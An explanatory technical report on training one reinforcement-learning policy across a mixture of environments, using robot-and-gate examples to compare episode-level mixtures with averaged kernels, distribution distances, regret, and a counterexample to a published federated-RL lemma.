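# Training one policy on a mixture of environments: how performance changes when the deployment dynamics differ

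## Environments, policies and the ways to measure a mismatch

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. How well a policy performs depends on how the environment responds to those actions, and engineers often train a policy in one environment and use it in another. Robots are the standard example. Real trials are slow and wear out hardware, so an engineer trains the robot's policy in a simulator, without knowing exactly how slippery the real floor will be. A common remedy is to train on many simulated floors of varying slipperiness, then put the robot on a real floor that matches none of them. Researchers use theory and experiments to study how much performance the policy loses on the real floor, and what they must know about the floors to predict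 that loss.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the robotics work, describes friction as hard to model. Simulators often understate it, and a policy trained only with too little friction can send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In this report, an environment is one MDP. The environments we compare share their states, actions and rewards and differ only in their kernels. For example, a slick floor and a rough floor give two different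 kernels for the same robot with the same goal. The deployment environment, where the trained policy will be used, has the kernel $Q$.

A memoryless policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action from the current state alone. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far in the episode (one run from start to finish). In a single MDP, some memoryless policy always attains the best possible result, so using the history can't improve on it.

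Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

$$V_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$. The same quantity determines how far ahead a policy's consequences matter. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proves that, for rewards in this range, the first $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps account for all but $\varepsilon$ of the value. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 47 steps.

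### A gate, and where the robot spends its time

Suppose a robot stands in front of a gate. It can be in one of two states, "at the gate" or "through", and once through, it stays through. Each step spent through earns a reward of 1 and each step at the gate earns 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the gate, the robot can push or walk round. Pushing gets it through by the next step with probability 0.9 if the hinge turns easily and 0.1 if the hinge is stiff. Walking round means searching along the fence for a gap, which succeeds with probability 0.4 per step with either hinge. If an attempt fails, the robot remains at the gate.

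The visitation distribution records how a policy divides its discounted time among states and actions. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, define it as

$$d_P^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. There is a more concrete way to read it. Discounting, as Lobel and Parr (2024) recall in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, is equivalent to a world that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The visitation distribution then gives the odds of what the robot was doing when the world ended.

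Under the policy that always pushes, the robot is still at the hard gate after $t$ steps only if all $t$ pushes failed, which has probability $0.9^t$. The contributions to the share of time at the gate are 0.1, then $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$, then 0.0656, and so on, a geometric series that sums to $0.1/(1-0.81)=0.5263$. A balance equation is a quicker way to get the same result. The share $x$ equals 0.1 from the start plus the discounted inflow from earlier steps, $0.9\times0.9\times x$, which gives $x=0.5263$. The remaining 0.4737 is the share of time spent through the gate.

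Value follows directly from these shares. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$ over states and actions; weighting by $\gamma^t$, adding over $t$ and exchanging the two sums gives

$$V_P(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

For the hard gate that is $0.4737/0.1=4.737$. The same calculation covers the other cases.

| Policy | Gate | Chance of getting through, per step | Share of time at the gate | Share of time through | Value |
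|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | easy | 0.9 | 0.1099 | 0.8901 | 8.901 |
| Always push | hard | 0.1 | 0.5263 | 0.4737 | 4.737 |
| Always walk round | either | 0.4 | 0.2174 | 0.7826 | 7.826 |

The best policy is to push at the easy gate and to walk round at the hard one.

### Distances between distributions

Measuring how different two environments are requires a distance between probability distributions. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects ten such distances, and four recur in work on changing dynamics. Below, $\mu$ is the distribution of the next state after a push at the easy gate, where the agent gets through with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The same distribution at the hard gate is $\nu$, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

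Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_x|\mu(x)-\nu(x)|$$

The total variation distance here is 0.8. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Papers scale this distance differently. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors use a version twice as large. Touati and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, and Lobel and Parr state their results in the sum of absolute differences, which is also twice as large.

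The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu)=\sum_x\mu(x)\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between the two gates is 1.758. KL depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite when the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second. If a third gate is rusted shut, the KL from the rusted gate to the easy one is $\log 10\approx2.303$, but the KL from the easy gate to the rusted one is infinite because a push can open the easy gate but never the rusted one.

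Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, bounds total variation (TV) in terms of KL. For the easy and the hard gate it gives a usable bound of 0.94, where the true value is 0.8. For the rusted and the easy gate it gives 1.07, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) lists a second inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, whose bound never exceeds 1. For the rusted and the easy gate it gives 0.949, where the true value is 0.9.

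The chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides by the second distribution's probability:

$$\chi^2(\mu,\nu)=\sum_x\frac{(\mu(x)-\nu(x))^2}{\nu(x)}$$

The chi-squared divergence of the easy gate from the hard gate is 7.11. Of this, 6.4 comes from one outcome, getting through, which has a probability of only 0.1 under the hard gate. The divergence is therefore very sensitive to events that are rare under one kernel and common under the other. Like KL, it is asymmetric, and papers differ in the order of its arguments.

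All of these treat states as mere labels. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\inf\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}(X,Y)]$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw $X$ from $\mu$ with a draw $Y$ from $\nu$. If the far side of the gate lies 2 metres away, the easy and the hard gate are $0.8\times2=1.6$ metres apart.

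For robots, the choice of measure can completely change how large a mismatch appears. Suppose a sliding foot stops at exactly 1.00 metre on one floor and exactly 1.01 metres on another. The total variation between the two outcomes is 1, the maximum, because they never coincide, but the Wasserstein distance is only one centimetre. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two states, then $W\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le D\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, a chain that *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states in a more general form. No comparable bound holds in the reverse direction on a continuous space. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density $1+\sin(2\pi nx)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, whose ripples become finer as $n$ grows. Its Wasserstein distance from the uniform density, $1/(2\pi n)$,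 shrinks to zero, while the total variation stays at $1/\pi$, about 0.32.

The measured mismatch also depends on which distributions one compares. A kernel is a table of distributions, with one entry for each state and action, so to express the distance between two kernels as a single number, one must take either the distance at the worst entry, where they differ most, or an average over the entries. The gates differ by 0.8 in the worst entry and by 0 in every entry that does not involve pushing. Their visitation distributions under constant pushing differ by 0.416 in total variation, about half the worst-entry figure. When there are many possible environments, one can also compare distributions over environments, for instance the proportion of stiff hinges in training and in the field.

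### Same-policy gap and deployment regret

"The policy lost performance when the dynamics changed" can mean two things. It can refer to the same-policy gap, $V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)$, which is the difference in a fixed policy's value between environments $P$ and $Q$ (bounds usually concern its absolute size). It can also refer to deployment regret, $\max_{\pi'}V_Q(\pi')-V_Q(\pi)$, which is how much higher the value in the deployment environment $Q$ would be under the best policy for $Q$ than under the trained policy $\pi$.

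A robot trained at the easy gate learns to push. When it is deployed at the hard gate, its same-policy gap is $8.901-4.737=4.164$. Its regret is smaller, $7.826-4.737=3.089$, because even the best policy at the hard gate does worse than pushing does at the easy one. A robot trained at the hard gate learns to walk round, which is worth 7.826 at either gate, so its same-policy gap is zero. But at the easy gate it has a regret of 1.075 because it never pushes. A test that checks only whether performance held up after deployment would not detect this regret. If there were no way round the fence and pushing were the only option, the first robot would still have a same-policy gap of 4.164 but no regret, and better training would not help.

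The two quantities are linked, though. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for the training kernel $P$ and $\pi^*$ the best policy for $Q$. Lobel and Parr add and subtract terms to write the regret as

$$[V_Q(\pi^*)-V_P(\pi^*)]+[V_P(\pi^*)-V_P(\pi)]+[V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\pi$ is the best policy under $P$. Regret is therefore at most the sum of two same-policy gaps, one for each policy, so doubling any bound on the gap that holds for every policy gives a bound on regret. For the robot that moved from the easy to the hard gate, the brackets sum to $0-1.075+4.164=3.089$. In practice, training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the middle bracket can be positive by as much as the trained policy's return under $P$ falls short of the best possible.

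Simulators alone are not enough to estimate the gap or the regret for a real deployment. The gap is easier to estimate, because the engineer already has the simulated half and needs only some runs of the trained policy on the real floor. Regret also requires the value of the best policy for that floor, and finding that policy means training on the floor or having an accurate model of it. Muratore and colleagues describe measures of transfer that also differ in what they require. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient compares performance scores from a simulator with scores from real runs. Their own simulation optimisation bias needs no real runs, but it assumes that the target environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. That assumption is reasonable for the next gate from the same factory but doubtful for a gate that has weathered outdoors for ten years. Without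 access to the deployment environment or that assumption, one can only put an upper bound on each quantity, and this requires assuming a limit on how far $Q$ can lie from the kernels used in training.

### Where the subject came from

Kearns and Singh proved such a bound, which they named the simulation lemma, for a different purpose. Their algorithm explores an unknown MDP, builds a model of the states it has visited often, and plans in that model, so they had to show that a policy's return in a slightly wrong model stays near its return in the true MDP.

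Operations researchers came to the problem through conflicting data. *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Steimle, 2019) begins with two well-established risk calculators that disagree about a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke, so the best plan for treating blood pressure and cholesterol depends on which one the doctor believes. The thesis proposes a multi-model MDP, in which each candidate model has a weight and the goal is to find the one policy with the highest weighted value. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch proposed the same idea at about the same time, under the name "concurrent" MDPs, and Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) published the framework as *Multi-model Markov decision processes*.

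In robotics, the practice developed ahead of the theory. Domain randomisation means training in a simulator whose parameters the engineer redraws at random. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes results by repeated random sampling. Their list of early robotics work includes that of Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added noise to sensors and motors during learning and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. The current wave of work began in about 2017. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised only the appearance of the simulated scene, hoping that the real world would look like "just another variation", and obtained an object detector accurate to 1.5 centimetres on real images. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer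 of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. They trained a robot arm to push a puck while varying 95 simulator parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm and the friction of the puck. They drew masses and damping once per episode, but varied the time between actions and the sensor noise at every step.

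## What it means to mix environments

Peng and colleagues redrew the masses in their simulator once per episode and the time between actions at every step. The timing of the draw changes the problem that the policy has to solve. A robot that faces one unknown hinge for a whole episode can treat a failed push as evidence that the hinge is stiff, but if the hinge changes at random between pushes, the robot can't use that failure to predict the next push. The same policy can therefore have very different values in the two cases, even though the environments and their weights are the same.

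### One draw per episode

In an environment mixture, chance picks environment $i$ with probability $w_i$ at the start of the episode. The agent then acts in that environment until the episode ends, and nobody tells it which one it is in. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

$$V_w(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,V_{P_i}(\pi)$$

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) calls this a latent MDP, because the draw stays hidden. It lists five earlier names, including hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP and concurrent MDP. Steimle's multi-model MDP has the same structure, and Su and Petrik (2024) keep that name in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*. The papers differ mainly in the policies they allow. Kwon and colleagues let the policy use the whole history, while Su and Petrik restrict it to the current state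 and time step, because such policies are easier to compute, check and deploy.

The weights can be frequencies, as when a factory fits half its gates with stiff hinges, or degrees of belief, as when there is only one gate and the engineer does not know which kind it is. Su and Petrik mention expert judgement, Bayesian inference from data and equal weights as ways to set the weights. The formula for the value is the same in every case.

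Domain randomisation fits the definition too. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, point out that an engineer who chooses a distribution over simulator parameters also chooses a distribution over MDPs. Each training episode then runs in a newly drawn MDP, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest average return. This description covers parameters that stay fixed within an episode, such as Peng and colleagues' masses, but not those that the simulator redraws independently at every step.

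The same sum appears in federated reinforcement learning, even though no environment is drawn. Several agents, each in its own environment, learn one policy without sharing their recorded experience. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, give the example of smart-home devices in households with different habits. Their objective is the average of the policy's values over the $n$ environments, which is a mixture with weights $1/n$.

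### One draw per step

Suppose instead that chance redraws the environment before every transition. The agent then faces a single kernel, the averaged kernel:

$$\bar P(s'|s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(s'|s,a)$$

The averaged model is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it, which explains much of its appeal. Su and Petrik average the models, solve the resulting MDP, and use its policy in the mixture. They call this the Mean Value Problem and describe it as the simplest dynamic-programming approach to a multi-model MDP. Jin and colleagues call the averaged model the "imaginary environment" because it need not match any of the real ones, and *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents it as a proxy for analysing federated algorithms.

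An algorithm can end up solving the averaged kernel even when its stated objective is the value in the mixture. This happens with QAvg, one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues propose. Each agent keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action and updates it in its own environment, and a server averages the tables from time to time. If the server averages after every update, all agents start each update with the same table $Q$. Each agent's update contains the term $\gamma\sum_{s'}P_k(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, so averaging over agents replaces $P_k$ by $\bar P$. The agents therefore learn as if they were all in the imaginary environment. Jin and colleagues prove that the tables converge to the optimal ones for $\bar P$ with any finite number of updates between averages.

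### Sums of products and products of sums

To see when the difference matters, consider a trajectory: a start state $s_0$, an action, a next state, and so on up to $s_T$. Let $\rho(s_0)$ be the probability of the start state. In the mixture the trajectory has probability

$$\rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t|s_t)\;\sum_i w_i\prod_{t}P_i(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

and under the averaged kernel it has probability

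$$\rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t|s_t)\;\prod_{t}\sum_i w_i\,P_i(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

A trajectory's probability under the mixture and its probability under the averaged kernel include the same factors for the initial state and the policy's actions. The transition probabilities form a weighted sum of products under the mixture and a product of weighted sums under the averaged kernel. Any transition that has the same probability in every environment can move outside the sum. If at most one transition in the trajectory depends on the environment, at most one factor stays inside the sum, and the two expressions are equal. When this holds for every trajectory that the policy can produce, the averaged kernel gives the policy's exact value on the mixture.

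A robot that gets only one push per episode satisfies this condition, however different the hinges are. So does a robot that only walks round the fence, because the hinge never affects its transitions. Environments that differ only in their rewards would cause no problems either, because the trajectory probabilities would be identical and, for a memoryless policy, one could average the rewards. Problems arise when the same unknown fact about the environment affects two or more transitions in an episode.

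### A gate with a price on each try

A variant of the gate example shows how large the error can become. The robot stands at the closed gate and can try to open it or leave. Each try gives a reward of −0.2, whether or not it succeeds. If the gate opens, the robot receives a further 1 and the episode ends. Leaving gives a reward of 0.3 and also ends the episode. There is no discounting. A try succeeds with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B, and the two environments have equal weight. Under the averaged kernel, every try therefore succeeds with probability 0.5.

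If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the value $v$ of the policy "always try" satisfies $v=-0.2+p+(1-p)v$, which gives $v=1-0.2/p$. A robot that never gives up always collects the 1 in the end, but it needs $1/p$ tries on average, and each try subtracts 0.2.

| Setting | Chance that a try succeeds | Average number of tries | Value of "always try" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.778 |
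| Environment B | 0.1 | 10 | −1 |
| Mixture | 0.9 or 0.1, fixed for the episode | 5.56 | −0.111 |
| Averaged kernel | 0.5 at every try | 2 | 0.6 |

Under the averaged kernel, trying has a value of 0.6 and leaving has a value of 0.3, so a planner that uses this kernel chooses trying. In the mixture, the resulting policy has a value of −0.111, which is 0.411 less than leaving at once.

The first try succeeds with probability 0.5 in both settings, so the discrepancy must come from later tries. Kwon and colleagues give the rule for updating the weights as an episode unfolds: multiply each weight by the probability that its environment gave to the observed transition, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. After one failure the weights become proportional to $0.5\times0.1$ for A and $0.5\times0.9$ for B, that is, 0.1 and 0.9. The second try therefore succeeds with probability $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$,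 and the third with probability 0.110. Under the averaged kernel the figure stays at 0.5 for ever. The chance that the gate is still shut after five tries is 0.295 in the mixture and 0.031 under the averaged kernel. (A policy with memory could take the hint and give up after a failure.)

QAvg would make this mistake. Its convergence proof requires a discount factor below 1, so suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the robot collects its reward of 1 on the step after the gate opens. Always trying is then worth 0.455 under the averaged kernel but 0.046 in the mixture, while leaving is still worth 0.3. The averaged tables would converge to always trying, even though leaving is worth more in the mixture.

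When the environments are similar, evaluating a policy under the averaged kernel introduces little error. With success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, "always try" is worth 0.596 in the mixture and 0.6 under the averaged kernel.

### Learned models, sampled step by step

Many reinforcement-learning programs learn a model of the environment from data and plan inside it. To represent uncertainty, they often train an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state. The networks' predictions differ where data are scarce, so a simulated run needs a rule for which network makes each prediction. Choosing that rule is again a choice between the two kinds of mixing.

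Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) describe both options in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five networks on resampled versions of the same data and scored each candidate plan by simulating 20 copies of the system, which they call particles. The TS1 variant assigns each particle a random network at every step. Averaging over that choice gives exactly the averaged kernel, with a weight of one fifth on each network. The TS∞ variant keeps each particle on the same network for the whole trial, so the particles together form an environment mixture.

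Chua and colleagues assume that the true dynamics do not change over time, and note that TS∞ is consistent with this assumption. TS∞ also lets a program separate two sources of spread that TS1 blends. Particles that share a network differ only because that network predicts random outcomes, whereas differences between the networks' averages reflect a lack of data and can be removed by collecting more. In the priced gate, half the remaining particles would get through at every try under TS1, but under TS∞ most of the particles assigned to B would still be outside after five tries.

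In their experiments on four simulated control tasks, the type of network had a large effect on performance, but the more advanced ways of carrying predictions forward brought only minor improvements, smaller than the gate example might suggest. One likely reason is that the networks learn from overlapping data and make similar predictions in the states that the system visits often, as in the gate with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The planner also restarts from the real state at every step, so errors can build up only over its planning horizon. Neither factor helps much when the networks make very different predictions about something that the plan relies on repeatedly.

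Redrawing the model at every step remains common. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes sampling a network uniformly at each prediction step as the typical way to run such an ensemble. In the master's thesis *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano (2022) also chooses a model for every transition, but with probability $1-\varepsilon$ an adversary picks the model that is worst for the policy, and otherwise the choice is random. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is the ordinary ensemble, which gives an averaged kernel. Smaller values give more weight to whichever model is worst in the current state. Because the adversary can switch models at every step, it may combine the bad parts of several models in one episode, so the policy trains on dynamics that no single model in the ensemble describes.

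### Two gates in a row

The averaged kernel overestimated performance in the priced gate example, but it can also underestimate it. Suppose there are two gates in a row with the same kind of hinge, easy in A and stiff in B. The robot gets one try at each gate, and a failure ends the episode.

| Outcome | In A | In B | Mixture | Averaged kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both gates | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
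| Passes the first, finds the second shut | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Finds the first shut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot earns a reward of 1 for passing both gates, the averaged kernel gives a value of 0.25, but the true average is 0.41. If it earns 1 for ending up between the gates, for example because its job is to report a faulty second gate, the averaged kernel again gives 0.25, but the true average is 0.09. The two values in the last row are equal because that outcome depends on a single transition.

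Covariance explains the sign. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the probabilities of two successive transitions in environment $i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i x_i y_i-\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i y_i\Big)=\mathrm{Cov}_w(x,y)$$

Success is likely in A and unlikely in B, so two successes have a positive covariance, $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Failure is unlikely in A and likely in B, so a success followed by a failure has a covariance of −0.16. These covariances are the differences in the table. Their magnitude is proportional to the square of the difference between the environments' success probabilities, and falls to 0.0025 when those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

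The second row contradicts a published result. Lemma 1 of Jin and colleagues states that for every state and every policy, the average of the policy's values over the environments is at least its value under the averaged kernel. For the robot that earns 1 between the gates, this would mean $0.09\ge0.25$. Discounting does not remove the contradiction, because the reward arrives after two steps in both calculations, which multiplies both sides by $\gamma^2$.

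The counterexample does not depend on an odd reward. The gate in the previous section, which gives a steady reward for being through, is also a counterexample. Always pushing is worth 8.901 at the easy gate and 4.737 at the hard one, an average of 6.819. Under the averaged kernel, each push succeeds with probability 0.5, so the share of time at the gate is $0.1/(1-0.9\times0.5)=0.1818$ and the value is 8.182.

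The proof fails at one identifiable step. For a fixed policy, write the transition probabilities between states in environment $i$ as a matrix $P_i^\pi$ and the rewards as a vector $r^\pi$. The values are then $\sum_k\gamma^k(P_i^\pi)^k r^\pi$. Jin and colleagues average this over the environments and replace the average of the $k$-th powers by the $k$-th power of the average, on the assumption that this can only lower the result. For non-negative numbers the assumption is correct, since the average of the squares is never below the square of the average. For matrices and $k=2$, with $\bar P^\pi$ as the average matrix, the difference is

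$$\sum_i w_i (P_i^\pi)^2-(\bar P^\pi)^2=\sum_i w_i\,(P_i^\pi-\bar P^\pi)^2$$

and the square of a matrix can have negative entries. With two gates, the entry that leads from the start to the far side is $+0.16$ and the entry that leads from the start to the space between the gates is $-0.16$.

Restricting the size of the rewards would not repair the lemma. If the lemma held for all rewards between 0 and 1, it would still hold after replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$. This replacement changes each value $V$ to $1/(1-\gamma)-V$, both in the separate environments and under the averaged kernel, which reverses the inequality. The average of the values across environments would then have to equal the value under the averaged kernel for every policy, but the gates example shows that the two can differ.

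Jin and colleagues used Lemma 1 to justify optimising in the imaginary environment. They argued that the best policy there attains the largest lower bound on the average value, but this justification fails because the lemma is false. Their convergence proof for QAvg and their Lemma 2 do not depend on Lemma 1. Lemma 2 is a two-sided bound on the difference, which they prove separately using the Bellman equation (the rule that a state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows). The averaged kernel can still serve as an approximation when the environments are similar, but its value cannot be relied on as a cautious estimate.

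### A kernel that depends on the policy

Averaging the transition kernels with the initial weights fails because the environments do not stay equally likely as the episode goes on. With the right weights, a single kernel can reproduce how much time a memoryless policy spends in each state in the mixture.

Let $d_i(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ in environment $i$. It satisfies the balance equation from the previous section, which now reads

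$$d_i(s')=(1-\gamma)\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_i(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P_i(s'|s,a)$$

The share of time in the mixture is $d_w(s)=\sum_i w_i d_i(s)$. Multiply the balance equation by $w_i$, add over the environments, then divide and multiply by $d_w(s)$ inside the sum:

$$d_w(s')=(1-\gamma)\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_w(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P^{\pi}(s'|s,a)$$

$$\text{where}\quad P^{\pi}(s'|s,a)=\sum_i\frac{w_i d_i(s)}{d_w(s)}\,P_i(s'|s,a)$$

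This is the balance equation of a single environment with the kernel $P^\pi$. For $\gamma<1$ it has only one solution, so $d_w$ is the visitation distribution of $\pi$ in that environment, and the value follows from it as before. The weights can be arbitrary in states that the policy never visits. The derivation requires a memoryless policy because $\pi(a|s)$ must be the same in every environment. If the robot could choose actions based on earlier failures, its actions would carry information about the hinge.

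If an episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, the new weight $w_i d_i(s)/d_w(s)$ is the posterior probability of environment $i$, given that the robot was in state $s$ when the episode ended. An environment therefore gets more weight in a state if the policy tends to get stuck there in that environment.

In the priced gate there is no discounting, and the expected number of tries can take the place of the share of time. The policy "always try" makes 1.11 tries on average in A and 10 in B, so the weights at the gate are 0.1 and 0.9. A try then succeeds with probability 0.18, and the formula $1-0.2/0.18$ gives −0.111, the value in the mixture. (The figure of 0.18 also appeared as the chance on the second try, but only by an accident of these numbers.)

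A different policy produces a different kernel, even though the gates are the same, because the posterior depends on how long the robot stays at the gate. If the robot tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to try or leave, it usually leaves before the stiff hinge can delay it much. It spends on average 1.05 steps at the gate in A and 1.82 in B, and under the resulting kernel a try succeeds with probability 0.393. As the chance of trying approaches zero, the success probability rises to 0.5, the value under the averaged kernel.

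$P^\pi$ reproduces the total time in each state but not the timing. It gives the first try a success probability of 0.18, but the true figure is 0.5. Su and Petrik avoid this error by fixing the number of steps and keeping separate weights for each step. Their weight for a model, a state and a time step is the joint probability that the model is the true one and that the agent is in that state at that step. They start from the initial weights and compute forward one step at a time, separately for each model. Dividing each weight by the sum over models gives the posterior over models for that state and step. With two gates, a robot at the second gate has posterior probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it passes with probability 0.82. Multiplying by the 0.5 probability of reaching that gate gives the 0.41 in the table.

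Weight-Select-Update, an earlier algorithm by Steimle and colleagues, uses the initial weights to choose the action in every state. Su and Petrik object that reaching a state gives evidence about which model is true. For example, a robot that has reached the second gate has probably met an easy hinge, but the algorithm still gives A and B equal weight there. The correct weights depend on the policy's earlier actions. The best action in a state therefore depends on how the policy got there as well as on what happens afterwards, while in an ordinary MDP it depends only on what happens afterwards.

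### The starting state can decide the best policy

In a single MDP, one memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Theorem 1 of Jin and colleagues shows that a mixture need not have such a policy. For some environments, the policy that is best from one starting state does worse than another policy when both start from a different state.

Jin and colleagues give an example with a rich state, a poor state and an action in the poor state that carries a small penalty. In environment 1, the agent can fall from the rich state into the poor one, where the action achieves nothing. In environment 2, an agent that starts rich never becomes poor, but one that starts poor can use the action to reach the rich state. An agent that started rich and is now poor must therefore be in environment 1, where it should never take the action. An agent that started poor may be in environment 2, where the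 action is well worth the penalty. A memoryless policy can't distinguish these cases and must use one rule for the poor state, so the best rule depends on where episodes begin. The effect also appears in a version where small leak probabilities connect all the states, so it doesn't depend on parts of an environment being cut off.

The same reversal occurs with the gates when the second has the prices of the priced gate and the first allows one try with no penalty for failure. Two policies differ only at the second gate, where one always tries and the other leaves. A robot that starts at the second gate gets −0.111 on average from trying and 0.3 from leaving. A robot that starts at the first gate passes it with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. From this start, trying at the second gate is worth $\tfrac12(0.9\times0.778-0.1\times1)=0.30$, and leaving is worth $\tfrac12(0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.3)=0.15$.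 This could not happen in a single MDP, because if two policies differ only in one state, the one that does better from that state does at least as well from every other start.

The kernel $P^\pi$ therefore depends on the starting distribution as well as the policy, so a full specification of a mixture must include where its episodes begin. If every training episode starts at the first gate, the policy may be wrong for robots that start at the second, even if the proportions of hinges in deployment match the training weights exactly.

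A single MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, show that this need not hold for several environments, where the best common policy may have to choose its actions at random or vary them with the time step. At the priced gate, for example, a robot without memory does better by trying the gate with some probability strictly between 0 and 1 than by always trying it or always leaving.

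## How far one policy's value moves when the dynamics change

The value of a policy in a mixture is a weighted sum of its values in single environments. Predicting what the policy loses in deployment therefore requires knowing how much its value differs between two kernels. For a fixed memoryless policy $\pi$ and kernels $P$ and $Q$, the same-policy gap $V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)$ has an exact formula, and most published bounds come from discarding part of it.

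### The exact identity

Let $v_Q(s)$ be the value of $\pi$ from state $s$ onward in $Q$. Imagine a robot that runs in $P$ for $t$ steps and then moves to $Q$ for good. If it moves one step later, exactly one transition changes: the next state comes from $P$ instead of $Q$, and everything after that happens in $Q$ either way. For a robot that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the change is worth

$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-Q(s'|s,a)\big)\,v_Q(s')$$

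A robot that moves at once earns $V_Q(\pi)$, and one that never moves earns $V_P(\pi)$, so the gap is the sum of these changes over all $t$. The change at step $t$ carries a factor $\gamma^{t+1}$, because $v_Q$ starts counting at the next state. The visitation distribution gives step $t$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and the robot has been in $P$ up to that point, so

$$V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

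In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) derive the same identity from the Bellman equation. They add and subtract the value of $v_Q$ after a transition in $P$.

For the robot that always pushes, let $P$ be the easy gate and $Q$ the hard one, with $\gamma=0.9$. At the hard gate, being through is worth 10 and standing outside is worth 4.737. The probability that a push gets the robot through is 0.8 higher at the easy gate than at the hard one, so $e=0.8\times(10-4.737)=4.211$. The robot spends a share 0.1099 of its time pushing, and $9\times0.1099\times4.211=4.164$, which is the gap found earlier.

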